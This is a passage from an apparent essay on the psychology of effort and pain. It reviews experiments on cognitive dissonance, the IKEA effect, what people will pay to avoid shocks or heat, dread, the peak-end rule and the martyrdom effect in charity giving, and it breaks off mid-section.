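Dissonance has been tested in more experiments than the other explanations, but the largest of them gave it little support. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, recruited 4,898 people at 39 laboratories in 19 countries and analysed data from 3,822 of them. Two groups of students wrote arguments for a policy that most of them opposed, usually a tuition increase. The experimenters told one group to write the arguments and reminded the other that they were free to refuse. A third group, also free to refuse, wrote about a neutral topic.

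Students who had a choice didn't change their minds more than those who didn't, although most versions of the theory predict that they would, because someone who is following orders has an excuse for what she wrote. On a scale where higher numbers mean more support for the policy, the average was 2.60 among students who had a choice and 2.66 among those who didn't. Both groups were more favourable than the students who wrote about something neutral, who averaged 2.14. The neutral writers also had a choice, and the difference between them and the other students who had one was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small.

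So arguing for the policy did seem to change students' minds a little, but perhaps because someone who spends five minutes thinking of arguments for higher fees may find one that convinces her. The students who argued against their own views did report more discomfort and conflict, as dissonance theory predicts. But among those who were free to refuse, the more uncomfortable students ended up less favourable to the policy. If discomfort drives people to change their minds, we would expect the opposite. This result isn't decisive, because students with strong opinions were probably both more uncomfortable and harder to persuade.

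Critics of the replication argue that the students given orders didn't experience them as orders. These students rated their freedom to decline at 4.44 out of 9, near the middle of the scale, while those reminded of their choice rated it at 6.50. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) reply that participants in the equivalent group reported feeling even freer in nine earlier studies, whose researchers still interpreted the results as support for the theory.

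The essay experiments don't directly test effort justification, because the students suffered very little and their essays didn't earn them anything they could overvalue. Sleegers and colleagues say that they tested one experimental method and did not disprove the theory. Even if the essay experiments showed no effect, the women in the 1959 experiment might still have liked the group more because of what they had gone through.

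The replication does make the dissonance explanation of that experiment less convincing. The experimenter had stressed that no woman was obliged to take the embarrassment test, and on the usual account, she needed a justification partly because she was free to refuse. Small samples in old experiments are also a more general worry. Sleegers and colleagues found that 104 earlier studies using the essay method averaged fewer than 17 people per condition. They calculate that a study needs 86 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a typical effect in social psychology. Aronson and Mills had 21 per group. In groups that small, only a large difference is likely to be statistically significant, so even if their effect is real, they probably overestimated its size.

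### Hard-working pigeons

Pigeons presumably don't feel a need to justify their decisions. If they also value things more after working for them, a simpler process than cognitive dissonance must be able to produce the effect.

Zentall describes an experiment in which pigeons pecked a key to make two colours appear, one of which led to food. On some trials a single peck produced one pair of colours, and on others 20 pecks produced a different pair. The food was the same in both cases. When the pigeons later chose between the two rewarded colours, they picked the one that had followed 20 pecks in 69.3% of choices, where 50% would mean no preference. Adults who clicked a mouse to produce abstract shapes showed a similar preference, choosing the shape that had taken 20 to 30 clicks over the one that had taken a single click 65.2% of the time.

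In Zentall's explanation, people come to prefer the shape that brings the bigger improvement from one moment to the next. Suppose each trial starts at zero, one click brings a person down to −1, 25 clicks bring her down to −4, and the rewarded shape in either case takes her up to +5. The shape that follows one click improves things by 6 and the shape that follows 25 clicks improves them by 9, so she comes to prefer the second shape.

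If this is right, any unpleasant event should have the same effect, whether or not it takes effort. In a study by Zentall and two colleagues, children did a simple task with shapes and saw a short cartoon when they chose correctly. Sometimes they had to wait six seconds before the task, and they later preferred the shape that had followed the wait 62.3% of the time. Pigeons also preferred colours that had followed a wait (66.3%) or the absence of an expected meal (66.7%), and starlings preferred a colour they had learned about while hungry. Waiting six seconds takes no work, so effort does not easily explain these results.

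Two other research groups failed to find the effect in pigeons. Zentall thinks the birds often need more training than the 20 sessions that were enough in his first study. One of the groups gave several birds extended training, but Zentall objects that these birds were already used to infrequent rewards and may not have minded 20 pecks. Both replies are plausible, but they came after the failures, and they make the hypothesis harder to test.

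In another experiment, the pigeons got food from one feeder after 30 pecks and from a different feeder after one. Over training, their preference for the 30-peck feeder increased by 20.5% compared with a control condition. Zentall cautions that this doesn't mean they preferred to work harder. On the test trials, they were choosing where to eat, and their choice didn't affect how much they had to peck.

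Contrast is unlikely to fully explain the effect in people. Inzlicht and colleagues note that in many classic studies, people who got a good enough incentive for their effort were less likely to raise their opinion of the result. Dissonance theory predicts this, because the incentive justifies the effort. Zentall offers a contrast explanation for one famous experiment, in which people who had done a tedious task found it more interesting if they got $1 for recommending it than if they got $20. He suggests that the task looks worse when compared with $20. This explanation is ingenious, but contrast could explain almost any result if we have enough freedom to choose which things people are comparing.

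### The IKEA effect

People also overvalue things they have made. In *The IKEA Effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) gave 52 students either a plain black IKEA storage box to assemble or the same box already assembled. Each student then named the most they would pay for it. A random draw set the price, and students who had bid at least that much bought the box at that price, so they had nothing to gain by bidding less than they thought it was worth. The builders bid 78 cents on average and the others 48 cents. The often-quoted 63% premium comes from this 30-cent difference, on a box that neither group much wanted.

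In a second experiment, people folded paper frogs and cranes. They bid 23 cents for their own, while other people bid 5 cents for the same objects and 27 cents for ones that experts had made. A further 14 students bid 19 cents on their own cranes and guessed that the average student would bid 21. They seem not to have realised that other people would value their cranes less than they did.

If effort alone raises the value of things, more effort should raise it further. Norton and colleagues tested this with Lego sets of 10 to 12 pieces. They paired up 118 students and asked each to bid on their own set and their partner's. Some students received sets already built, some built theirs, and some built theirs and then took them apart.

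| What the student did | Bid on own set | Bid on partner's set |
|---|---|---|
| Received it built | $0.32 | $0.26 |
| Built it | $0.84 | $0.42 |
| Built it and took it apart | $0.43 | $0.29 |

The students who took their sets apart had done the most work and handled the pieces longest, but they bid about half as much as those who stopped when the set was finished. They bid 14 cents more for their own sets than for their partners', but this difference wasn't statistically significant. The lower bids are hard to explain by dissonance, since students who built a set and then took it apart had more to justify. They are also hard to explain by contrast if building is unpleasant, but the students may not have found it so. Many people enjoy putting together a dozen pieces of Lego, and the experiment compared building with not building rather than hard building with easy building.

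Leaving work unfinished seems to have a similar effect. In the last experiment, 39 students assembled an IKEA box, but Norton and colleagues stopped some of them two steps before the end. Those who finished bid $1.46 on average, and the others bid 59 cents. Part of the difference may be because the unfinished box was a slightly worse product, though little work remained. Every group did some building, so it isn't clear whether the unfinished work added a little value or none. The builders in the first experiment had bid only 78 cents for an IKEA box, which suggests that the size of the effect varies a lot between small samples.

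Norton and colleagues explain the pattern by competence. People like to see that they have brought something about, and a finished box shows them that they have. *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (2017) again found that people would pay more for products they had assembled, but attributes this to psychological ownership, the feeling that a thing is one's own. Either explanation could account for the Lego results, because a heap of bricks gives people little sense of achievement or ownership. In both explanations, effort matters because of what it produces. A student who felt just as strongly that she had made the box, but without any effort, would presumably value it as much.

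### Work ahead and work behind

In a 2025 experiment with 91 people in Warsaw, Marcowski, Białaszek and Winkielman compared how people view effort before and after they make it (*Effort Can Have Positive, Negative, and Nonmonotonic Impacts on Outcome Value*). People can still avoid effort they haven't made yet, but once they've made it they can't get it back, so they lose nothing by thinking well of it.

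Participants chose repeatedly between a mug worth 15 zlotys, about $4, and a sum of money. Some would have to climb 45, 75, 115, 175 or 270 stairs to get the mug, while others already owned it, supposedly because they had climbed that many. The sum rose or fell after each choice until the person was indifferent between the two. Everyone did a version with an imaginary mug, money and stairs. Some also did a "real" version, in which they first did 270 steps on a stepping machine, saw the mug, and knew they would receive what they had picked in one of their choices.

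People chose the mug less often the more stairs they would have to climb for it. In the real version, when they had already done the climb, they chose it more often the more stairs it had supposedly required. This second effect was weak and only just distinguishable from zero (estimate 0.10, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.19). In the imaginary version, past effort slightly lowered the mug's appeal.

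Everyone in the "real" version did the same 270 steps before knowing anything about a mug, and was then told that the mug had required 45 stairs in one round and 175 in another. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to being told about past effort, which may differ from how they respond to physically feeling it.

People differed a great deal from one another. Marcowski and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's choices, to show how the value of the mug changed with effort. With the climb ahead, the value fell steadily for 41% of people and rose steadily for 8%. With the climb behind them, it fell for 25% and rose for 16%. For the rest, about half the sample in each case, it changed direction, either rising and then falling or the reverse. Their formula for the curve is:

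Value = x × [1 + ωδ₁E^γ₁ − (1 − ω)δ₂E^γ₂]

Here x is the value of the mug without any effort, and E is the effort as a share of the maximum. The positive term is the value that effort adds, and the negative term is the value it takes away. The δs set the strength of these effects, the γs set how quickly they grow as effort increases, and ω is the weight on the positive term. In one of the paper's illustrations, ω is 0.5, the δs are 4 and 3, and the γs are 1.5 and 3. The value of a 15-zloty mug then rises to 25 zlotys at about three-quarters of the maximum effort and falls to 22.5 at the maximum.

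The formula predicted 73% of choices correctly when the climb lay ahead, compared with 67% for the next-best formula. But a curve this flexible will also fit careless answers, so some of the people who appear to change direction may just have been inconsistent. Marcowski and colleagues also found that ω was higher for past effort, and interpret this as more weight on the positive side. This is hard to verify because ω only appears multiplied by one of the δs, so a large weight on a weak influence gives the same curve as a small weight on a strong one.

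### Liking the work itself

The 8% whose valuation rose with the climb still ahead of them are the people in that experiment most likely to like effort. But even they may have wanted the exercise, and Marcowski and colleagues say their model isn't meant to separate enjoyment of effort from enjoyment of its benefits.

Effort could become enjoyable through learning. Hard work usually brings more reward than idleness, and an animal that is repeatedly rewarded after working hard may come to associate the feeling of effort with the reward, as a dog can learn to associate a bell with food. The psychologist Robert Eisenberger called this learned industriousness. Inzlicht and colleagues describe how rats that had to press a lever hard for a reward later persisted longer at running down a track than rats that only had to press lightly. College students and children rewarded for demanding mental tasks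 also worked harder afterwards on unrelated tasks than those rewarded for easy ones.

These results show that willingness to work can carry over from one task to another. It is less clear that the rats and students had come to like effort. They may just have disliked it less, or expected hard work to be rewarded again. Zentall again suggests a contrast effect, in which a new task seems easier after a hard one and harder after an easy one. People who began with the hard task should then persist longer than those who began with the easy one.

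Some people seem to enjoy thinking hard. Psychologists call this trait the need for cognition, and it is fairly stable over a person's life. According to Inzlicht and colleagues, people high in this trait need less incentive to take on demanding mental tasks, and sometimes seek them out. Many animal species will also work for food when they could get identical food without working. This is probably the hardest result to explain if effort is only a drawback, though an animal that keeps pressing a lever may be learning something useful about where food comes from. Similarly, a person who likes crosswords may want to find the answers, and would probably not enjoy an equally tiring hour of copying random letters.

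People may also choose effort to relieve boredom, which they feel when they have nothing to do or only something very easy. This fits the idea that effort is a drawback only when there is something better to do with one's mind. Someone who chooses a puzzle over sitting in an empty room therefore hasn't shown that she likes effort, just as the volunteers who felt relieved at moderate heat hadn't shown that they liked the heat. Inzlicht and colleagues point out, however, that dull tasks can also be very effortful, because it is hard to keep paying attention to them.

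Mountaineering is the favourite example of effort that people want for its own sake. The title of the economist George Loewenstein's 1999 essay on it calls it a challenge for utility theory. Inzlicht and colleagues cite the essay but concede that the evidence is anecdotal. Climbers' reports also fit more than one of the formulas. A climber who says that the struggle is the point may mean that she values the struggle, or that a summit reached without one would be worth little to her. If she valued only the struggle, she should be about as happy to turn back just below the top as to reach it, provided she had worked as hard. I expect few climbers would feel that way.

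In *Effort paradox redux*, Inzlicht, Campbell and Saunders (2025) suggest that the value of effort may be partly an illusion, in which people credit the work with feelings that come from its result. A climber who is elated at the summit, for example, might sincerely remember the ascent as more enjoyable than it was. The researchers also consider that people who seek effort may just be maximising their rewards, in which case there is no paradox, or that it may be useful for effort to be both attractive and unpleasant, because this keeps people from doing too little or too much.

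### Do people avoid only wasted effort?

Some psychologists deny that effort is unpleasant. In the Neuroscience News article *Humans Avoid Wasted Effort Rather Than Exertion*, Nathalie André summarises a 2026 paper she co-wrote. She argues that effort is a neutral cost, like money. People don't hate spending money, but they don't want to pay more than they have to, or to pay for nothing. Similarly, they take the easier of two tasks when the rewards are equal, because any extra effort would be wasted.

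Some of André's evidence comes from children. Ten-month-old infants who have watched an adult keep trying at something difficult try harder themselves. At around six, children smile more after succeeding at a hard task than at an easy one. She argues that neither would happen if effort were naturally unpleasant. She also cites studies in which adults preferred doing something to doing nothing, and in which busy people were happier than idle ones, even when they had no choice about being busy.

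The evidence from children is weaker than she suggests. Children who smile after a hard task have just succeeded at it. They may value the success more because it was hard but still have disliked the work, as many adults do with exams. The infants may have learned from the adult that trying harder would help them succeed, even if they found trying unpleasant.

The comparison with money explains several other findings well. The students who took their Lego apart had wasted their work, and their bids were low. People also exert effort much as a sensible person spends money. Otto and colleagues describe a body of research in which the heart's response, a common measure of effort, is strongest when a task is difficult but possible and success is worth it.

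But people's choices can't show whether effort is unpleasant. Someone who feels neutral about hard work but prefers to save effort and someone who finds it mildly unpleasant will both take the easier job at the same pay, and both will take the harder one if it pays enough. They differ only in how they feel while working. People report frustration and fatigue during demanding tasks, which is evidence against André's view, at least for the tasks psychologists set. However, those tasks are usually pointless to the people doing them, and remembering which letter appeared three places back may be unpleasant mainly because they have no reason to care about it.

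## The price people put on pain, and how memory changes it

If people dislike pain, they should pay to avoid it and want money for enduring it, and the amounts should reflect how much they dislike it. In economics, willingness to pay is the most someone would pay for relief, and willingness to accept is the least they would take to endure the pain. Willingness to accept is often higher, because people's budgets limit what they can pay but not what they can ask for.

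### Why an auction rewards honest bids

People who are only asked what pain relief is worth to them can name any figure, because they won't have to pay it, and people who are haggling have a reason to name a low one. Experimenters avoid both problems by asking for a bid and drawing a price at random. The bidder buys the relief at that price only if the bid was at least as high. Norton and colleagues sold IKEA boxes the same way.

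Suppose escaping a round of shocks is worth 30 pence to a participant. If she bids 40 and the price is 35, she pays 5 pence more than escape is worth to her. If she bids 20 and the price is 25, she gets the shocks, although she would have paid 25 to avoid them. Her bid affects whether she buys but not how much she pays, so she does best by bidding 30. A second-price auction works the same way, except that the highest rival bid replaces the random price.

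If the price is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a maximum M, and relief is worth v to her, a bid of b (no higher than M) brings her on average:

Average gain = (v × b − b²/2) / M

This is largest when b equals v. If v is 30 pence and M is 80, an honest bid gains her 5.6 pence on average, and a bid of 20 or 40 gains her 5.0. Bidding a third too high or too low therefore costs her only about 0.6 pence per round, so other things could easily influence her bids.

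### Does pain have a stable price?

In 2009 Ivo Vlaev and colleagues used an auction to sell relief from electric shocks. In each round, people received some money and a shock, then bid to avoid more shocks of the same strength. They bid more to avoid medium shocks after a run of mild ones than after a run of strong ones. They also bid more when they were given more money for that round, but their overall wealth made no difference.

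Someone with a settled price for a medium shock would have bid about the same throughout. Recent shocks may have changed the pain itself, though. Leknes and colleagues found that the same heat hurt less when the alternative was worse, so a medium shock may have hurt more after mild ones. The effect of cash in hand is harder to reconcile with a settled price, because a pound from an earlier round buys as much as a pound from this one.

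A later market experiment more clearly separated what people would pay to avoid a pain from which pain they preferred. Thirty people bid against others for relief from two equally painful shocks, one to the arm and one to the leg. The experimenters controlled the rival bids and gradually raised or lowered them for one of the shocks but not the other. In a second-price auction, bidders have no reason to change their bids in response to other people's. But people's bids moved towards the rival bids, and they bid too much while prices were falling and too little while prices were rising. When the experimenters then asked which shock they would rather have for longer, they were still indifferent.

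The price also depends on who gets hurt. In *The effect of uncertainty on pain decisions for self and others*, people bid 8.06 units of money on average when the pain was their own, 9.30 when it was a romantic partner's and 9.53 when it was a stranger's. They may have wanted to avoid seeming selfish, since they presumably didn't think that strangers suffer more. In *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, people were more reluctant to profit from a stranger's pain than from their own, but this difference disappeared when they stood to lose money instead of gaining it.

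Pain can also change how people value money. *The effect of acute pain on risky and intertemporal choice* reports that people in pain more strongly preferred smaller sums now to larger ones later. If so, people might name a different price for the same shock depending on whether they were already in pain.

### Money as a pain scale

Even so, money may be a better measure of pain than the usual scale from one to ten. The economist Carlos Alós-Ferrer objects that on that scale "one person's three might be another's five" (Lancaster University, *How much does it hurt?*). He and his co-workers tested an alternative on 330 people in Zurich, mostly students (Garagnani, Schweinhardt and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Numerical Measures of Human Feelings*).

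Participants each felt one painful stimulus on the forearm and rated it on the standard scales. They then chose repeatedly between 10 Swiss francs without pain and a larger sum with the same pain again. If someone refused 17.50 francs but accepted 20, their price for the pain was 10 francs, the difference between 20 and the 10 offered without pain. The computer picked one of each participant's choices at random and carried it out, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. *The price of pain* (Slimani, Rainville and Roy, 2018) describes a similar method, in which people accept or decline offers that combine a shock to the ankle with a sum of money.

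The Zurich researchers ran three experiments, randomly assigning each person to a milder or stronger version. The first used electric shocks at 5 or 10 volts, and the second used five seconds of heat at 48°C or 50°C. In the third, everyone felt the 50°C heat after wearing either a painkilling cream or an identical placebo for half an hour. The table gives the average rating, converted to a scale from 0 to 100, and the average price in francs.

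| Experiment | Rating, milder | Rating, stronger | Price, milder | Price, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | 49 | 59 | 5.59 | 16.43 |
| Heat | 39 | 54 | 4.53 | 18.11 |
| Heat after cream or placebo | 67 (cream) | 56 (placebo) | 5.19 | 20.66 |

The prices distinguished the groups much better than the ratings did. In the third experiment, people who had received the painkiller even rated the heat as more painful. Garagnani and colleagues suggest that these people had expected to feel nothing. About 96% thought they had the placebo, and they may have rated the pain as they imagined someone without a painkiller would.

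These results give some sign that the price people put on pain is stable. The placebo group and the hotter group in the second experiment felt the same heat, and their average prices, 20.66 and 18.11 francs, did not differ significantly. But the Zurich experiments kept the context fixed, since everyone chose from the same list of sums after feeling a single stimulus, and Vlaev's bidders changed their prices when the context changed. People seem to agree that they should be paid more for more pain, but they don't seem to have a set price for a given amount of pain that holds across situations.

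It is less clear that the price measures how much a particular person hurts. Across individuals, prices correlated with ratings on the standard 0-to-10 scale at only 0.18, 0.32 and −0.15 in the three experiments. Two extra degrees of heat also quadrupled the average price while raising the average rating by just over a third. This may be because people rated how intense the pain was but set their price by how much they minded it. Garagnani and colleagues think their method measures the part of pain that makes people want to avoid it.

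Almost nobody in the Zurich study chose pain when it brought no extra money. One choice was between 10 francs with the pain and 10 francs without it. Only two of the 330 participants took the pain when they saw all the choices in an ordered list, and six did when the choices came one at a time in random order, perhaps out of carelessness. Yet in an American laboratory, nearly half of a group of students gave themselves electric shocks for no money.

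### Shocks in an empty room

Timothy Wilson and colleagues published that experiment in 2014, and *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (Eder, Maas and colleagues, 2022) describes it. Fifty-five undergraduates first felt a mild shock, and 76% said they would pay not to feel it again. Each then sat alone for 15 minutes with instructions to entertain themselves by thinking, and could press a button to repeat the shock. Twenty-five of them (45%) pressed it, most only once or twice, though one person pressed it 190 times.

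Among the 42 students in Wilson's study who had said they would pay to avoid the shock, 67% of the men and 25% of the women shocked themselves. The researchers concluded that many people found being alone with their thoughts so unpleasant that even a shock was a welcome distraction.

Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, looked at the same data and disagreed. Most of the 42 students never pressed the button, and only 17% pressed it more than twice in 15 minutes. On average, the students had found the period of thinking somewhat enjoyable and had rated the shock close to neutral, at 4.12 on a scale where 1 was very unpleasant and 5 was neutral. Of the 18 who shocked themselves, 14 gave some kind of curiosity as their reason and four mentioned boredom. Twelve of the 18 said they had been thinking about pleasant things, such as friends and beach holidays.

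Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) reply in *Would you fund this movie?* that the students already knew what the shock felt like. One student wrote of wanting to see whether it was as painful the second time. Wilson and colleagues ask why anyone who found thinking so enjoyable would interrupt it to check whether something unpleasant was still unpleasant. They add that people are often wrong about their own reasons. Both points are fair, but a person can be having a pleasant enough time and still want to test the shock out of curiosity, so a single press in 15 minutes is weak evidence of desperation.

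Eder and colleagues tested the two explanations in four experiments with 254 people in Germany. They adjusted the shocks until each person found them slightly painful, then raised the current by 30%. In the first experiment, people could press any of four buttons, which gave a weaker shock, the familiar one, a stronger one or one of random strength. Of the 70 people, 62 (89%) shocked themselves, and most tried every kind of shock, though someone who just wants a distraction should choose the weakest.

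In the second experiment, people sampled all four buttons beforehand, which should have satisfied some of their curiosity. The proportion who shocked themselves fell to 47 of 59 (80%). Eder and colleagues report this drop as significant, but their test statistic matches one that treats the first experiment's percentage as exact rather than as an estimate from 70 people. Allowing for the uncertainty in both samples, a drop this large would happen by chance about one time in ten. The median number of shocks per person rose from 10 to 22, whereas it should have fallen if people pressed mainly to find out what each button did.

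The third experiment included an inactive button. Thirty of 34 people still shocked themselves, and people pressed the weak-shock button a median of 13.5 times and the inactive one 6.5 times. Eder and colleagues think this counts against the idea that people shock themselves to escape their thoughts, because the inactive button offered a painless distraction. But pressing a button that does nothing is hardly more interesting than sitting still, so a bored person might well prefer something she can feel. People also used the button with the weakest shock most.

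In the last experiment, some people received reminders of pleasant topics they had listed earlier, some received reminders of unpleasant ones, and some received no reminders. Overall, 59% shocked themselves, and the differences among the groups were small enough to be due to chance. People in the third and fourth experiments pressed most in the first few minutes, starting after less than a minute on average. Boredom usually builds up over time, so this pattern fits curiosity better than boredom. But people may also have pressed the button because they assumed the experimenter expected them to, having taped electrodes to their arm and left a large button in front of them.

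### Curiosity about pain

Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan tested curiosity more directly. The Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes* describes how they had 54 students wait with ten prank pens, supposedly left over from another study. Some students saw five red pens that would give a shock when clicked and five green ones that wouldn't. The others saw ten yellow pens and knew only that some had batteries. Students with yellow pens clicked about five on average, while those with red and green pens clicked about three (two red and one green).

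The pens were more tempting when students didn't know which ones would shock them. But even students who knew clicked more of the shock pens than the harmless ones. Uncertainty about which pens would shock them can't explain that. Perhaps they wondered how strong the shock was, or found it more amusing to click a pen that did something.

The students may have enjoyed their experiment with the pens, so Hsee and Ruan also measured how people felt afterwards. They showed people 48 buttons that played either running water or nails scraping on a chalkboard. People clicked about 39 buttons when most had a question mark and 28 when most had a label. Those who clicked more felt worse, and so did those who faced mostly unknown sounds. In another study, with hidden pictures of insects, people clicked less and felt happier if they first had to predict how they would feel. Chicago Booth's *Why Curiosity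 Gets the Better of Us* quotes Hsee's suspicion that scientists, too, may seek knowledge out of curiosity without sufficiently considering the risks.

The unknown buttons had high decision utility and low experienced utility. People put up with the unpleasant sound to satisfy their curiosity. The effect of making a prediction suggests that some of them would have decided, on reflection, that finding out wasn't worth it.

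### Heat or hard thinking

People pay to avoid the letter-memory task, and they sometimes accept pain to avoid it too. Vogel, Savelson and colleagues (2020), in *Forced choices reveal a trade-off between cognitive effort and physical pain*, asked 39 volunteers in Montreal to choose between 20 seconds of the task and 20 seconds of heat on the forearm. The task ranged in difficulty from watching for the letter X to comparing each letter with the one four places back. The five heat levels were set for each volunteer so that the weakest should feel like about 10 out of 100 and the strongest like 80, with a maximum of 49°C. Each volunteer made 50 choices and got what they chose each time.

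The harder the task, the more often people chose the heat instead. When the choice was between the hardest task and the strongest heat, they chose the heat about 28% of the time. Both options lasted equally long, so they weren't choosing the heat to leave early.

Vogel and colleagues tried several formulas for how bad each level of the task was, measured against the heat. The best was:

Aversiveness of the task = k × N²

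N is the number of places back and k is how much each person dislikes the effort. Going from three places back to four therefore adds seven times as much aversiveness as going from zero to one. The researchers caution that they set the levels by task difficulty, and that the curve might have looked different if they had used people's ratings of effort.

The volunteers may have been avoiding failure more than effort. They saw their accuracy after each round, and few people can do the four-back version well. Mistakes carried no penalty, so anyone who disliked only the effort could have chosen the task and done it without trying. Volunteers performed better than chance at every level, so most of them evidently did try. Some may therefore have chosen a burning pain in the arm to avoid spending 20 seconds getting the task wrong.

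Stronger heat also sped up people's decisions to do the task instead, but a harder task didn't speed up their decisions to take the heat. Vogel and colleagues suggest that pain sets off a more primitive urge to escape, which seems plausible, although people may also have needed longer to persuade themselves to accept the heat.

### More pain, to get it over with

Many people would rather get a dental appointment over with than put it off. Standard theories of choice predict that people will postpone anything bad, because future bad experiences count for less than present ones. Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2013), in *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain*, measured how much extra pain people will accept to get it over with sooner.

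Researchers gave 35 people in London choices between two series of shocks to the back of the hand, a sooner one and a later one, up to about 15 minutes away. In half the choices the sooner series had more shocks, and in the other half the later one did. Someone who cared only about the number of shocks would choose the later series half the time. After the researchers excluded two people who didn't mind the shocks, the rest chose the later series 29% of the time and the series with more shocks in about a third of their decisions.

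People differed widely in ways the averages don't show. Eight of the 33 always chose the sooner shocks, however many there were. Of the other 25, twelve tended to choose sooner shocks, seven showed no preference about timing, and four preferred to wait. The last two wanted pain sooner when the delay was short and later when it was long.

The researchers explain this by dread, the unpleasantness of waiting for pain. In a simplified form of the model that fitted best, dread grows as the pain gets closer, and all the dread between now and then adds to the badness of the pain itself:

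Badness of pain due in T steps = pain × dᵀ + a × pain × (d + d² + … + dᵀ)

Here d is the factor by which a future pain is discounted for each step of delay, and a is the weight the person gives to dread. Suppose the pain is 10 shocks, d is 0.8 and a is 0.5. The pain counts as 10 if it comes now, 12 if it comes after one step, 14.9 after three and 18.9 after ten. It never counts as more than 20, because a distant pain causes little dread today. This person would take 18 shocks now to avoid 10 shocks ten steps later. Without dread (a = 0), those later shocks would count as only about 1.

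The pattern also appeared in a second experiment, where 30 people chose between imaginary dental appointments from today to 237 days away and picked the later one 38% of the time. In the shock experiment, describing the shocks as a reduction from a maximum, instead of an increase from a baseline, lowered the share of choices for the sooner shocks from 74% to 67%. So the price people put on pain depends partly on how it is described, as well as on recent pain and cash in hand.

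If waiting for pain is unpleasant, people may take more shocks now to minimise unpleasantness overall, without liking pain. But choosing sooner pain doesn't prove that the person would have felt bad while waiting, which is one reason *Social discounting of pain* uses "dread" only as a label for the choice. In the shock experiment, each choice was followed by shocks from earlier choices, so people who took one series early still had other shocks to wait for. Some people may just follow a rule of doing unpleasant things first.

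### A better ending

In all these decisions, people anticipate pain, but they usually judge a familiar pain by remembering it. A simple version of the peak–end rule predicts that judgement from the average of how much the pain hurt at its worst and how much it hurt at the end.

Suppose someone holds her hand in very cold water for a minute and rates the pain 8 out of 10 every ten seconds, for a total of 48. On another occasion she has the same minute, followed by half a minute in which the water warms slightly and her ratings fall to 7, 6 and 5. The total is now 66, which is 38% higher. But the peak–end average, which is the mean of the worst and last ratings, falls from 8 to 6.5 because the longer episode ends at 5. If she goes by memory, she will prefer the longer episode even though it involved more pain.

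In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had people hold one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, participants held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water gradually warmed to 15°C. Mind Hacks' *Why you might prefer more pain* (2013) notes that the first 60 seconds were equally painful in both trials. The extra 30 seconds still hurt, though for most people distinctly less. When asked later which trial they would rather repeat, a significant majority of participants chose the longer one.

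Someone could choose the longer trial without misremembering either one. People often like things to improve, so a person who knew that the second trial was longer might still prefer its gentler ending. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* instead attributes the result to how little duration matters when people look back on an unpleasant experience. The experimenters could distinguish between these explanations by showing people a record of both trials before they choose. Anyone who still picked the longer one would be showing a preference for better endings.

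Other evidence suggests that people don't usually want extra pain for the sake of a better memory. In *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory*, people considered painful experiences that they would either remember or forget. They rarely chose more future pain just because they would forget it. According to the study, they may have been thinking about the dread beforehand. Still, they evidently cared about pain they wouldn't remember, so many of the people who chose the longer cold-water trial had probably misjudged how much it hurt overall.

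### Colonoscopies with a few extra minutes

The same method worked in a hospital trial published in 2003. Donald Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Daniel Kahneman randomly assigned 682 patients to an ordinary colonoscopy or a slightly longer one. At the end of the longer one, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for a short time, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. Patients who had the longer version remembered the whole procedure as somewhat less unpleasant (4.4 against 4.9 on a ten-point scale). They were also somewhat more likely to return for another colonoscopy over the following years.

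Half a point is a small difference, and it came from adding discomfort that had no medical purpose. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, had already asked whether doctors should do this, since patients suffer more pain in total but judge the episode less bad. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argues that the findings pose no serious ethical dilemma. The return visits make the longer procedure easier to defend, because a patient who comes back may avoid cancer, which surely matters more to her than a few uncomfortable minutes. If nobody needed to repeat the procedure, the only benefit would be a slightly less unpleasant memory.

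Balca Alaybek and colleagues combined 174 results on the peak–end rule in a 2022 meta-analysis. Peak–end scores correlated at about 0.58 with people's later judgements of an experience, which is strong for psychology, while the length of the experience had practically no correlation with them. But the average of how people felt from moment to moment predicted their judgements about as well as peak–end scores did. An experience with a terrible peak and a bad ending usually has a bad average too, so it is hard to tell whether people's memories depend on the peak and ending or on the average.

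The cold-water experiment can't settle this either. In the example above, the average rating is 8 for the short trial and 7.3 for the long one, so someone who remembered only the average would also prefer the long trial. It is more certain that people give little weight to how long a pain lasted, and this alone is enough to make them choose more pain.

### The limits of laboratory pain

Ethics committees stop researchers from causing severe pain, so all these prices are for mild or brief pain that people can escape. Vogel and colleagues describe heat rated 80 out of 100 as the most they could ethically use. Eder and colleagues could not exceed 5 milliamps. The Zurich researchers chose temperatures that would not damage skin, applied the heat for five seconds, and let anyone leave without giving a reason. Being able to stop probably makes pain easier to bear.

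Multiplying the price of a brief pain doesn't give a reliable price for a longer one. At 18.11 francs for five seconds, an hour of the 50°C heat would cost about 13,000 francs, but it would also cause a serious burn, and many people would presumably refuse it at any price. Someone who set her price for a longer pain from memory might charge too little, because she would neglect how long it had lasted.

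The people in these experiments had also agreed to be hurt. Everyone in Zurich was willing to take the pain again for 40 francs or less, but the researchers had told them about the topic in advance, so the people who hate pain the most probably didn't sign up. The Zurich and Montreal researchers also excluded anyone with chronic pain, so they didn't learn how much someone would pay for relief from pain she has had for years.

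## Suffering for a cause or a group

The volunteers in Zurich wanted money before they would accept pain, but charity runners pay to take part in a run. Other fundraisers fast, plunge into freezing water or walk barefoot over hot coals, although they could just send the money. *The Martyrdom Effect* (Olivola and Shafir, 2011) tested whether people give more to a cause when they expect giving to involve pain or effort. Participants decided how much to give before going through any pain or effort, so they weren't justifying a past ordeal, as the women in the severe initiation may have been.

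### A run or a picnic

In the months after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, Olivola and Shafir asked some American students to imagine a fundraising picnic for the victims and others a five-mile fundraising run. Students could take part by donating any amount, which the organisers would match, but runners had to finish the run first. The students offered an average of $23.87 for the run and $13.88 for the picnic, counting anyone who wouldn't attend as giving nothing.

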